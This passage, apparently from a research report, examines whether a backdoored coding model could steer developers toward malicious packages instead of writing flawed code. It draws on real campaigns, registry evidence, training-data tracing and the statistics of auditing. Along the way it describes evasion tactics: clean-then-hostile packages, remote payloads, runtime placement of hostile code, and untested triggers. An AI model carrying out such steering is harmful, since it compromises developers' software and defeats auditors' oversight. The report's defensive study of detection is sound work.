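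Booz Allen told Fox News that it had used the Chinese models online, where Heim thought they might be more prone to bias. Hirundo avoided this complication for one model by running Qwen3-Coder itself. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) reports that the company had the model build the same web service 190 times for each customer, then attacked the results with working exploits. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time for the American defence contractor and 59% of the time for the Chinese one. With 190 applications per customer, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

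Removing the model's political alignment closed the gap. This fits the innocent explanation, since undoing the political training should fix a weakness that it caused. But the removal might also have disabled a planted trigger that depended on the same associations. Hirundo also sells the treatment, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Even the Chinese contractor got a hackable application more than half the time, so the maker could plausibly blame incompetence.

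None of these studies set out to measure package recommendations, but one answer in Booz Allen's appendix suggests that political training might degrade them as well as code, as a side effect. MiniMax M2.5 reasoned that its rules forbade military work, but wrote the requested air-defence code anyway and included six "phantom imports", presumably of things that don't exist. One answer is far too little to establish that the training has this effect, but if it does, an excess of invented package names for American military customers could also be unintentional.

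### When only one model makes the mistake

A model's maker can credibly call a bad suggestion an ordinary error if every model makes it, but that excuse is weak when only one model recommends a harmful package. Models usually choose conventional packages, so if one regularly recommends `acme-uploads` and its competitors never do, the maker has to explain where the recommendation came from.

The table compares the excuses available to a maker.

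| Bad suggestion | Best excuse | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version with a known vulnerability | Most competing models recommend the same version | The model keeps choosing a vulnerable version that its competitors don't |
| Invented name that leads to malware | An attacker noticed the model's error and registered the name | Someone registered the name before any outsider could have seen the error |
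| Package that was malicious from the start | The package looked genuine and fooled the model | No competing model recommends it |
| Missing check in the code | Models and programmers leave out checks every day | The model leaves out more checks for some customers than for others |

When only one model suggests a particular package, that is much less suspicious if the name is invented than if the package already exists. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one model. Churilov found 2,282 invented names in 2026, of which 104 came from all five models and another 128 from exactly four. Even the two Anthropic models shared only about 18% of their combined invented names. A maker therefore has nothing unusual to explain if its model alone produces a particular nonexistent name, until malware appears under that name.

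A model's maker may also be innocent when no other model recommends the same existing package. A Chinese model, for example, may have been trained on more Chinese-language tutorials and so recommend packages that are popular in China. Or an outsider may have tampered with the model by planting praise for the package in web pages that only its maker used for training.

A patient attacker might spread mentions of `acme-uploads` in the hope that several companies' models would learn to recommend it. Mynavi News reports that a nonexistent package name spread without any attacker's help. An AI system apparently blended two real package names into `react-codeshift` and put it in instructions for coding agents. People copied the files, and the name reached 237 GitHub repositories. A researcher then registered it as a precaution, and downloads followed. If other companies' models also recommended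 `acme-uploads`, the maker of the malicious model could point out that its competitors made the same error, but more people would also have a chance to examine the package.

Unlike a package, a missing check has no name that an investigator could look for in other models' answers. The investigator can only compare how often each model writes flawed code, and it takes thousands of answers to establish that one model's rate is slightly higher.

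### Doubt about intent and doubt about the publisher

When code contains an inserted flaw, it may be clear that the model wrote the bad line but not whether anyone wanted it to. A malicious package's code usually makes the publisher's intent obvious, leaving doubt about who the publisher is and whether the model's maker knew. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) points out that registry uploads are anonymous. Once an attacker registers an invented name, a check that the package exists will pass, and the attacker can add convincing documentation. The maker can plausibly say that the package would have fooled anyone.

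A proven link between the model's maker and the package's publisher would remove both doubts, but even without one, the registration date could be incriminating. If somebody registered an invented package name before outsiders could use the model, and no other model produces that name, the publisher can't have learned it by watching the model make mistakes. Proving that a missing check in the code was intentional would probably take a confession, a leaked document or the training data itself.

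The excuse that a bad package suggestion was an ordinary error also gets weaker once someone reports the problem to the model's maker. Blocking one package name in a hosted model is easy, so a maker whose model keeps recommending known malware after a warning can hardly call it a mistake. Invented names are harder to block in advance because there are so many, but Spracklen and colleagues found that some models could detect package names they had invented with about 80% accuracy. A maker that did nothing about invented names would at least look negligent. By contrast, nobody knows how to stop a model from ever leaving out a security check, so a maker could receive many reports of missing checks and still credibly say it was working on the problem.

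## What the attacker must set up and what traces it leaves

Unlike an inserted flaw, a malicious package needs a registry account and usually a server. The objection to dependency steering is that both leave evidence. How much this matters depends on what the evidence contains and whether it leads to whoever tampered with the model or only to whoever published the package.

### What a registry records

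*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares the data that five registries publish about each release. npm's data always includes the publishing account. PyPI's data identifies a publisher only if the upload carries an attestation, a signed record of the automated build that produced it. An attestation also identifies the source repository, which ties the package to a second account, usually on GitHub.

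About four in ten regularly updated packages on each registry had at least one release with such a record. But only 17% of all uploads to PyPI over the year included attestations (PyPI, 2025), so an attacker who leaves one out won't look unusual.

Once a registry removes a malicious release, it also stops serving the release's records. Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct 41 malicious releases from security advisories and incident reports. The table shows what an investigator can expect to find.

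| Record | While the package is available | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing account | Public for npm releases, and for PyPI uploads with an attestation | In advisories and researchers' notes, if anyone wrote it down |
| List of versions and upload times | Public | The same |
| The package's files | Public | In the registry's own storage, on mirrors and with security companies |
| Download counts | Public, as totals that don't identify the downloaders | Still obtainable, at least for PyPI |
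| Signed proof of origin | Public, if the publisher supplied it | In copies that somebody saved |
| Login records | Visible to the registry's staff | Visible to staff, and to police who obtain them, for as long as the registry keeps them |

Package files are hard to get rid of, which is dangerous for users but useful to investigators. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI stores about 36 terabytes of deleted releases and abandoned uploads, as much as all its live packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, the servers that keep copies of PyPI for faster downloads. For the Go language, *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious modules often remained available through the official download proxy long after their source repositories had disappeared from GitHub.

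An investigator who finds `acme-uploads` in an old manifest could probably also learn that it was malware. Churilov notes that npm replaces a malicious package with a placeholder. Malicious PyPI packages disappear without one, but OSV, a public vulnerability database, keeps entries for malicious packages from both registries.

### How long malware stays available

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. These times start when somebody reports the package, so they leave out the time it went unnoticed. Attackers compromised telnyx, a genuine package, in the same campaign as LiteLLM. PyPI received the first report about telnyx 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package almost two hours later.

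PyPI (2024) said the time it took to remove malware had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes, although its chart left out nights and weekends, when no response team was on duty. Some malware still lasts for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

How quickly npm removes malware is less clear. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes a system that scans each new package before anyone can install it, which typically takes about five minutes, and can then hold or block it. The announcement gives no catch rate. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* points out that npm was already scanning every version after publication, and that thousands of packages reported by credible researchers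 are still available. It predicts that the new check will stop crude malware but miss packages whose first version is clean and whose hostile code is added weeks later.

Santos-Grueiro studied 41 releases from takeovers of genuine packages, which stayed up for a median of 3.1 hours. That figure is a poor guide to how long `acme-uploads` would stay up, because it would have far fewer users to notice something wrong.

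Ordinary flaws last far longer than most of this malware. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the release of a package's first vulnerable version and the publication of the vulnerability. Those flaws were in public code that anyone could inspect, whereas fewer people are in a position to find a flaw in a company's private code.

### What a waiting period costs an attacker

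A strictly applied one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates. Few projects had set a wait themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories between July 2025 and April 2026. Most of their settings specified seven days.

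These defaults do little against a new package that a model recommends. Dependabot's wait applies to updates of packages a project already uses, not to new ones that a coding agent adds. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has had a one-day cooldown by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro explains that it accepts a younger release when no older one fits the request. A package published this morning has no older release, so pnpm accepts it by default. Recent releases of pnpm enforce the cooldown strictly, but only if the user sets it explicitly.

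Even a strict waiting period hinders a patient attacker very little. The maker of a malicious model has to choose the package's name before training ends, and can publish a harmless version at the same time. By the time anyone uses the model, the package will be old enough to pass. The wait is a bigger obstacle when the attacker adds the hostile code later, because that release starts a new waiting period during which scanners can examine it. The attacker can avoid this by having the package fetch its hostile code from an outside server, since changing the code on the server doesn't create a new release.

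npm has closed one way of doing that. The Hacker News (2026) reports that npm 12 no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default and no longer accepts dependencies from outside web addresses. Projects can still allow either, as GitHub (2026) explained before the release. The first change removes malware's favourite moment to act. Of 219 malicious PyPI packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 94.4% attacked during installation.

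A malicious coding model can easily get around it, though. The model also writes the code that uses the package, so the attacker can put the hostile code in the function that the finished program will call. The attack then happens a little later, perhaps when the developer first tests the upload service.

### PhantomRaven

In October 2025 Koi Security noticed npm packages contacting the same suspicious domain during installation. It found 126 such packages, published since August and downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. The code in each package only printed "Hello, world!". But the manifest gave one dependency as a web address, so npm downloaded that dependency from the publisher's server and ran its installation script. npm's website listed the packages as having no dependencies. npm 12 now blocks this route by default.

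Koi called the campaign PhantomRaven. Many of the package names were shortened versions of real ones, such as `unused-imports` for `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi believes the publisher picked names that AI models tend to invent, and says people had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. Koi showed no model output to support this, and a person could easily shorten a name in the same way.

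The publisher was careless. The accounts used numbered email addresses from free providers and had similar usernames. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, a report for the security company Endor Labs, linked 88 later packages to the same operator even though they came from more than 50 accounts. The new domains had the same registrar and hosting company as the first. The code that collected information from victims' machines was identical to the original in 257 of 259 lines, and the author field still contained the same initials. When the report came out in March 2026, 81 of the 88 packages were still on npm.

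The author then contacted Endor Labs and denied malicious intent, saying the code was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to provide evidence for reports to them, some of which might earn a reward. Misal and Raj didn't name the author. They found no sign that the code had taken actual passwords or keys, but noted that it collected far more than a demonstration needed and that honest researchers don't usually rotate their accounts.

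The publisher of a hostile package can therefore claim innocence too, sometimes truthfully. OpenSourceMalware reports that between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages entering OSV from October 2024 to January 2025 came from researchers looking for rewards. The excuse would be much weaker if the publisher had used passwords the package stole.

During these exchanges, the author also replaced the code on one server with a harmless "Hello, world!" script. That disarmed every package that depended on the server, without any change on npm. A guilty publisher could remove the most important evidence in the same way, and it would then survive only if someone had saved a copy.

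### PromptMink

*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign against cryptocurrency developers that the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. The attackers used two layers of packages. The outer ones offered useful functions and contained no hostile code, but each depended on an inner package that stole secrets.

This arrangement made removal much less effective. npm took down one inner package on 7 October 2025, and the attackers published the same code under a new name that day. They then released a new version of the outer package that pointed to the replacement. The outer package kept its name and any reputation it had built. A malicious model could keep recommending an outer package like this no matter how many times npm removed the inner one.

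ReversingLabs had been detecting the replacement, `@validate-sdk/v2`, since October 2025. It later traced the package to a public project for an automated trading agent. A commit (a saved change in the project's history) had added the outer package, `@solana-launchpad/sdk`, on 28 February 2026, with Claude Opus credited as co-author. The outer package's own code contained nothing hostile, so a reviewer would have had to follow its dependencies as well, most of which were popular and genuine.

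Over seven months, ReversingLabs connected more than 300 versions of 60 packages to more than 20 domains and internet addresses. Pezo attributes them to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The evidence is the group's usual targets, its choice of hosting service, the layout of its servers and its persistence. Another group could imitate most of these habits, and the report names no individual.

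### `react-codeshift`

The invented package name `react-codeshift` apparently reached 237 repositories without an attacker's help, so there was no malware for a scanner to find. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, a post for the security company Aikido, Eriksen describes searching npm and GitHub for installation commands that named nonexistent packages. `react-codeshift` kept coming up, and Eriksen registered it in January 2026.

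The projects' histories led back to a single commit on 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, apparently without review. Most of the 237 repositories were copies of the project where that commit was made. One user put the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese.

The download figures suggest that agents were following the instructions. A newly claimed name of this kind normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. `react-codeshift` got about 74, then one to four a day. Eriksen attributed the later downloads to agents, which is plausible, but npm's totals don't identify the downloader.

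The commit shows only when the name appeared and which account added it, not which model produced it or what request the model was answering. The history would look the same if somebody had planted the name in order to register it later. The registration wouldn't reveal intent either. Churilov declines to infer intent from registrations of invented names because defenders reserve them too.

### From the package to the model

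Security companies found both malicious campaigns by examining packages, without needing to know whether a model had recommended them. This is a disadvantage of dependency steering compared with a flaw in private code. But the evidence they collected concerns the publishers and reveals very little about the models.

PromptMink has the best evidence of a model's involvement, but several explanations are still possible. The developer may have asked for `@solana-launchpad/sdk` by name. Claude may have found the package and trusted its documentation, which Pezo thinks the attackers wrote to appeal to coding agents. An altered instruction file could also have told Claude to use it. Nothing in Pezo's account suggests anyone had tampered with Claude itself, but npm's records and the project's history would look the same if someone had. Anyone can also add or delete the co-author credit, since it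 is just a line of text.

A record of the coding session would be more informative because it would contain the developer's request, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and the model's answers. It would show, for example, if the developer asked for a file-upload service and the model proposed `acme-uploads` unprompted. It might also reveal an altered instruction file. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, such a record exists only if the company's software saved one. The provider of a hosted model may have a copy, but an investigator who suspects the provider can't rely on it.

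An agent's explanation is less reliable. In January 2026 a bot called Zora wrote on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had used `@solana-launchpad/sdk` to create a cryptocurrency because the package had a function it needed. This confirms that agents were choosing the package. But a model that had learned to prefer the package could give the same explanation, and might have no access to the real reason.

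Relying on outside infrastructure therefore exposes the package's publisher much more than the model's maker. Even if the maker published the package itself, an investigator would have to connect a throwaway account to the company. Researchers linked the PhantomRaven and PromptMink accounts because the operators repeated themselves across dozens of packages. A maker that needed only one package would leave investigators much less to compare.

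### What a flaw leaves behind

An inserted flaw also leaves a good record, but inside the victim's company. A project's version history normally shows when each line was added and which account committed it, and it keeps the flawed line even after somebody fixes it. The company can consult this history years later without asking a registry. The history will usually identify the developer who accepted the code, and may also credit the model as a co-author.

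The attacker has to connect to the company's system to exploit the flaw, and the system's logs may record the connection. But the logs may also lead to an unrelated criminal who found the same flaw.

Investigators may also be able to trace a flaw to the data that taught the model to write it. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) presents CodeTracer, a method for model providers. It starts with a user's report containing the prompt and the bad code. A language model summarises what makes the code unsafe, in terms that don't depend on the names or layout the attacker chose. Another program compares the code with every function in the fine-tuning data, the examples used in later training, and picks the 500 most similar files. The language model then judges whether each file has the same unsafe behaviour.

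Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on CodeGen, an older family of coding models from Salesforce, with 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones. Across eight kinds of attack and three kinds of flaw, it missed at most about 3% of the poisoned files. Removing the files it identified cut the attacks' success rate to 3% or less. Each investigation took under a minute and cost 33 cents. CodeTracer also worked against attackers who knew the method and had padded their examples with irrelevant code or added comments to mislead the language model.

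Even a low rate of false alarms matters when the goal is to accuse someone. In one test, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.05%, but because only 20 files were poisoned, about two-thirds of the files it flagged were clean. A provider cleaning up its data could delete every flagged file with little loss, but an investigator would need to check each one before blaming whoever wrote it.

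CodeTracer also needs the cooperation of whoever has the training data, normally the model's maker. If an outsider had poisoned the data, an honest maker could use CodeTracer to find the source and clear its name. A malicious maker could refuse to cooperate, or hand over the data without the incriminating files. Somebody also has to recognise the bad code first, which is hard when the flaw is a missing check. Gao and colleagues assume that users report honestly, and concede that a fabricated report could mislead the method.

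The experiments didn't test package recommendations, but those should be easier to trace than missing checks. A model can learn to omit a check from training examples that have few words in common, whereas a model trained to recommend `acme-uploads` has probably seen that name many times. An investigator with the training data could start by searching for it. The results might show where the model learned the name, but a file that praises `acme-uploads` could have come from the maker, an outside attacker or somebody who just liked the package.

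## Whether an auditor can list and check a model's suggestions

A model that steers users towards a package has to name it, and a script can extract that name from an answer and look it up. An auditor could therefore ask a model for thousands of programs and check every package they name before anyone relies on the model. Nobody can make a comparable list of the security checks that flawed code leaves out, so this is a serious objection to the claim that dependency steering is stealthier.

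### Making the list

The auditor starts with ordinary programming requests and varies details that might act as a trigger, such as the customer, country, date or kind of project. Each varied request needs a counterpart that differs only in that detail, but it is easy to change the task by accident too. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) compared code written for eight American infrastructure sectors with code written for no particular customer. Its realistic sector prompts also changed the required inputs in six of nine tasks, so the study needed another set of prompts that changed only the vocabulary. In a package audit, changing the task would cause false alarms, because different tasks need different packages.

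An auditor needs more than real programmers' questions to list a model's suggestions. Churilov found that invented names made up about 5% of the packages models mentioned in response to AI-written requests, but only 2% to 3% for questions taken from Stack Overflow. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) describes HFuzzer, a testing tool that generates varied coding tasks and drew out more distinct invented names than an earlier method. Both results concern accidental errors, but more varied requests should also be more likely to reveal a hidden preference.

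Collecting answers is cheap. Churilov's run of nearly 200,000 cost about $1,160, and the 40,000 from DeepSeek's model cost $11.

A program then extracts the names and versions, which is hard to do accurately. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) describes a tool that checks the packages small open-weight models suggest. An early version searched each whole answer and treated words such as `github` in English sentences as packages. It abandoned 79% of requests because it repeatedly found suspicious names. After several corrections, the tool abandoned 30% of an overlapping set of requests.

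A malicious model maker could exploit anything the extractor overlooks. Churilov's extractor reads import lines and two kinds of install command, and takes only the first package from each `pip install` command. That is good enough for estimating error rates, but an auditor looking for sabotage would also have to read manifests, commands for other package managers, and outside addresses like the one BadSeek adds to web pages. The auditor would need to check the code the model writes rather than just ask it to recommend packages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that models' written recommendations were a weak guide to what they imported.

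### Checking the list

The auditor first checks the registry to see whether each package exists and when it appeared. Churilov checked names against two separate sources for each registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if every check agreed. Each round took less than an hour and a half.

The next step is to check the suggestions for known malware and vulnerabilities. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* listed every release within each warning's range of affected versions, then checked every version the models had chosen against that list. Where a model gave no version, the paper used the newest release. An auditor who does the same should record these cases separately.

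The remaining packages exist and are not on a list of bad packages. The auditor sends the same requests to other companies' models and looks for packages that only the suspect model recommends, or that it recommends much more often under one condition. Somebody then has to read each outlier's code, check its publisher's history and trace its dependencies.

Churilov's figures suggest that this work is manageable. After he removed obvious errors, 2,464 of the names the five models produced were missing from package lists compiled in 2025. Of these, 161 belonged to packages that were already in the live registries when the models named them. A small team could inspect that many, and a recently published `acme-uploads` would be among them. But this filter would miss a package that the attacker had published before 2025.

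Static analysis of the same answers is much less conclusive. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran ran two common tools on about 4,150 programs, written for tasks designed to invite nine kinds of weakness. The tools flagged 515 programs, all from tasks for three of those kinds. The researchers then read 90 programs from tasks for the other six kinds and judged 24 vulnerable, including 14 of the 15 that built web pages from users' input. An auditor can list such tools' warnings but can't rely on them to identify every flaw.

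The study found no significant effect from naming any of the eight sectors. Its tools flagged 14.0% of programs written for neutral prompts and 11.4% of those written for sector prompts. But each sector had only about 245 answers, too few to detect a difference of eight percentage points reliably.

### 19 answers or 410

The following calculation is this report's own. It uses CrowdStrike's rates of flawed code, 19% without the Tibet trigger and 27.2% with it. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% level, the earlier formula for comparing two flaw rates gives the number of answers, *n*, needed in each group:

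*n* = 7.85 × [0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728] / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

Now suppose the trigger instead makes the model recommend a package already known to be bad in 8.2% of answers. The auditor only has to see it once. The chance that *n* answers all leave it out is (1 − 0.082)^*n*, which falls to 20% when

*n* = ln 0.2 / ln 0.918 ≈ 19

The auditor doesn't need any answers without the trigger.

A more cautious attacker makes this difference larger. Halving how often the model recommends the package about doubles the number of answers the auditor needs, while halving the increase in flaws about quadruples it. If either effect were only 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need about 1,600 answers to see the package and 2.4 million in each group to detect the flaws. Scanners that miss some flaws make detection harder still. If a scanner found only half of them, it would measure CrowdStrike's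 rates as 9.5% and 13.6%, and the auditor would need about 950 answers in each group instead of 410.

If nobody has recognised the package as bad, one appearance proves nothing, and the auditor has to notice that the name is more common with the trigger. If the auditor already suspects the name, and it never appears without the trigger, a standard exact test needs six appearances with the trigger, which takes about 95 answers in each group. An auditor who tests 1,000 names needs a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, and therefore about 220 answers in each group. A positive result would show only that the trigger changes which packages the model recommends, and there may be a good reason for that.

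An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can test many candidates. The table shows how many answers the auditor needs with the trigger present when thresholds are strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in the statistical tests to about 5%.

| What the auditor is looking for | One known trigger | 1,000 possible triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Package already known to be bad | 19 | 19,000 |
| Unrecognised package among 1,000 names | 220 | 350,000 |
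| Rise in flawed code from 19% to 27.2% | 410 | 1.26 million |

The last two rows also require about as many answers without any trigger as for a single trigger. The first row needs no stricter threshold, because a chance difference between two groups can't produce a false alarm. A hit still doesn't prove malice, since honest models sometimes suggest packages that registries have removed as malware.

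The auditor may not even have a list of candidate triggers. If the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 varied requests, the known bad package will appear in 0.0082% of answers, and the auditor needs about 19,600 answers for an 80% chance of seeing it. At Churilov's average cost, those answers would cost a little over $100. The same trigger would raise the overall rate of flawed code from 19% to 19.0082%. Detecting that increase would take about 360 million answers from the suspect model and as many from a clean one, so in practice the auditor would have to guess the trigger to detect the flawed code.

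### How much honest models agree

An unrecognised package is easiest to spot when honest models nearly always choose the same alternative. When Ye and colleagues asked for a machine-learning package 100 times, DeepSeek-V3 always proposed `sklearn`, the import name of scikit-learn. GPT-4o wrote `sklearn` 89 times and `scikit-learn` nine times, and an auditor would have to count both names as one package.

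This result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero. Repeating a prompt at that setting adds little information, although they report that higher temperatures didn't change the choices much. Even if 100 independent answers all agreed, the model could still choose something else up to 3% of the time. The request was also about as easy as possible, since scikit-learn is one of the best-known packages in a popular field.

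Twist and colleagues found similar agreement on a wider range of work. They gave eight models 525 Python tasks that required an outside library, and each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The three most common were the same for every model. But the tasks were self-contained, and the models are now old. Twist and Zhang found that agents working in real projects imported almost 4,000 different external packages.

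A newer test shows that agreement depends on what the developer asks for. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, by the research company Amplifying, tested Claude Fable 5 with requests in 20 categories across four starter projects. The model chose GitHub Actions every time it picked a tool for automated builds, and Stripe every time it picked one for payments. For file storage, which the upload service needs, the most common choice had only a 30% share. In 13 of the 20 categories, the most common choice changed with the kind of project.

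Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 248 of the same requests and chose the same tool 80% of the time. An auditor comparing these two models from the same company would therefore find about 50 disagreements. Most would be easy to dismiss because both tools are well known. Still, an attacker would do better to imitate an obscure but plausible product in a category without a clear favourite than to offer an alternative to Stripe.

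Fable 5 also wrote its own code instead of choosing a product in 21.4% of its picks, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this trend continues, auditors will have fewer package names to check and more new code to search for flaws.

An auditor can also miss a bad suggestion because models agree on it. Nearly all of them recommend the vulnerable version of `requests`, so an auditor who only looked for unusual choices would not notice it. Looking up that version's known vulnerabilities would reveal the problem immediately.

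### Packages that exist but are wrong

A package can exist and still not be the one the developer needs. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) searched PyPI on 2 September 2026 for four names from Raj and Sahu's study: `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula` and `haystack`. All four existed. But `tabula` formats text tables and was last released in 2012, while developers who want to extract tables from PDF files need `tabula-py`. The `haystack` package searches a program's memory and is unrelated to the Haystack AI framework, which developers install as `haystack-ai`.

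Raj and Sahu's tool flagged 179 package suggestions as suspicious, and 90 of them named packages that existed. Four names account for 52 of those 90 flags, and they are also the correct import names for the packages developers probably wanted. Many of the flags may therefore have come from correct code, so Schipper goes too far in concluding that checking whether a package exists misses half the attack. The danger arises when a program reports that it can't find `tabula` and somebody installs a package under that exact name.

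A registry lookup can also fail to find a valid import. It finds nothing for `@ember/service`, which is valid in the Ember web framework, because the code comes inside another package. Schipper also checked the 34 package names that agents on one computer had proposed installing during August, and the only missing one was Schipper's own unpublished package. A crude first version of the extraction script had picked up the ordinary words `installation`, `both` and `binaries`, and all three were registered names.

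The registry's other data can help find suspicious packages that exist. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) looked for recent packages with an empty author field. In answers to 100 requests involving obscure or invented libraries, this method flagged two real packages with no malware record. They put the probability of a problem at only about 30% and stressed that both packages might be legitimate young projects. They treated the flag as a reason to look more closely, not to block the package.

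A prepared attacker could avoid such flags. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, 82% of the signal came from the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, both of which are easy to fake. A simple rule using only those two facts worked equally well. An auditor who checks only the package a model names will also miss a hostile package further down its dependency chain, as in the PromptMink campaign.

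### What a clean result leaves open

An audit covers packages as they were on the day of the check, and `acme-uploads` may become malicious later. With a saved list, the auditor can look up every name again each day without running the model, which would catch newly reported malware and newly registered names. In Churilov's data, the invented names that somebody eventually registered were typically registered about three months after the observation period began. But a lookup won't reveal new malicious code in an existing package until someone discovers it, so the auditor would also have to inspect new releases.

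The model can also change. Churilov asked DeepSeek's online service for V3.2, but some responses from the same period carried the identifier of V4 Flash, so he couldn't be sure which model had answered. A company that runs an open-weight model doesn't have this problem as long as it keeps running the same file.

The suggestion may also come from outside the model, as with the instruction files that Liu and colleagues altered. Ye and colleagues found that poisoned documentation sometimes worked when it made up only 0.01% of the material the model could search. An auditor therefore has to audit the coding agent with the files and documents it will use at work, and repeat the audit when those change.

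The hardest case for an auditor is a model that recommends a bad package only in response to a trigger the auditor never tests. If 40,000 answers contain no bad package, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model recommends one less than about once in every 13,000 answers to similar requests. That limit doesn't apply to a request containing an obscure phrase the auditor didn't try.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) presents a possible way around this problem that requires neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. The researchers repeatedly feed a model's output back to it, on the theory that a model trained on malicious examples will drift towards them. If this worked for dependency steering, the model might produce the attacker's package name unprompted, and the auditor could look it up. An inserted flaw might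 appear the same way, but the auditor would still have to recognise it.
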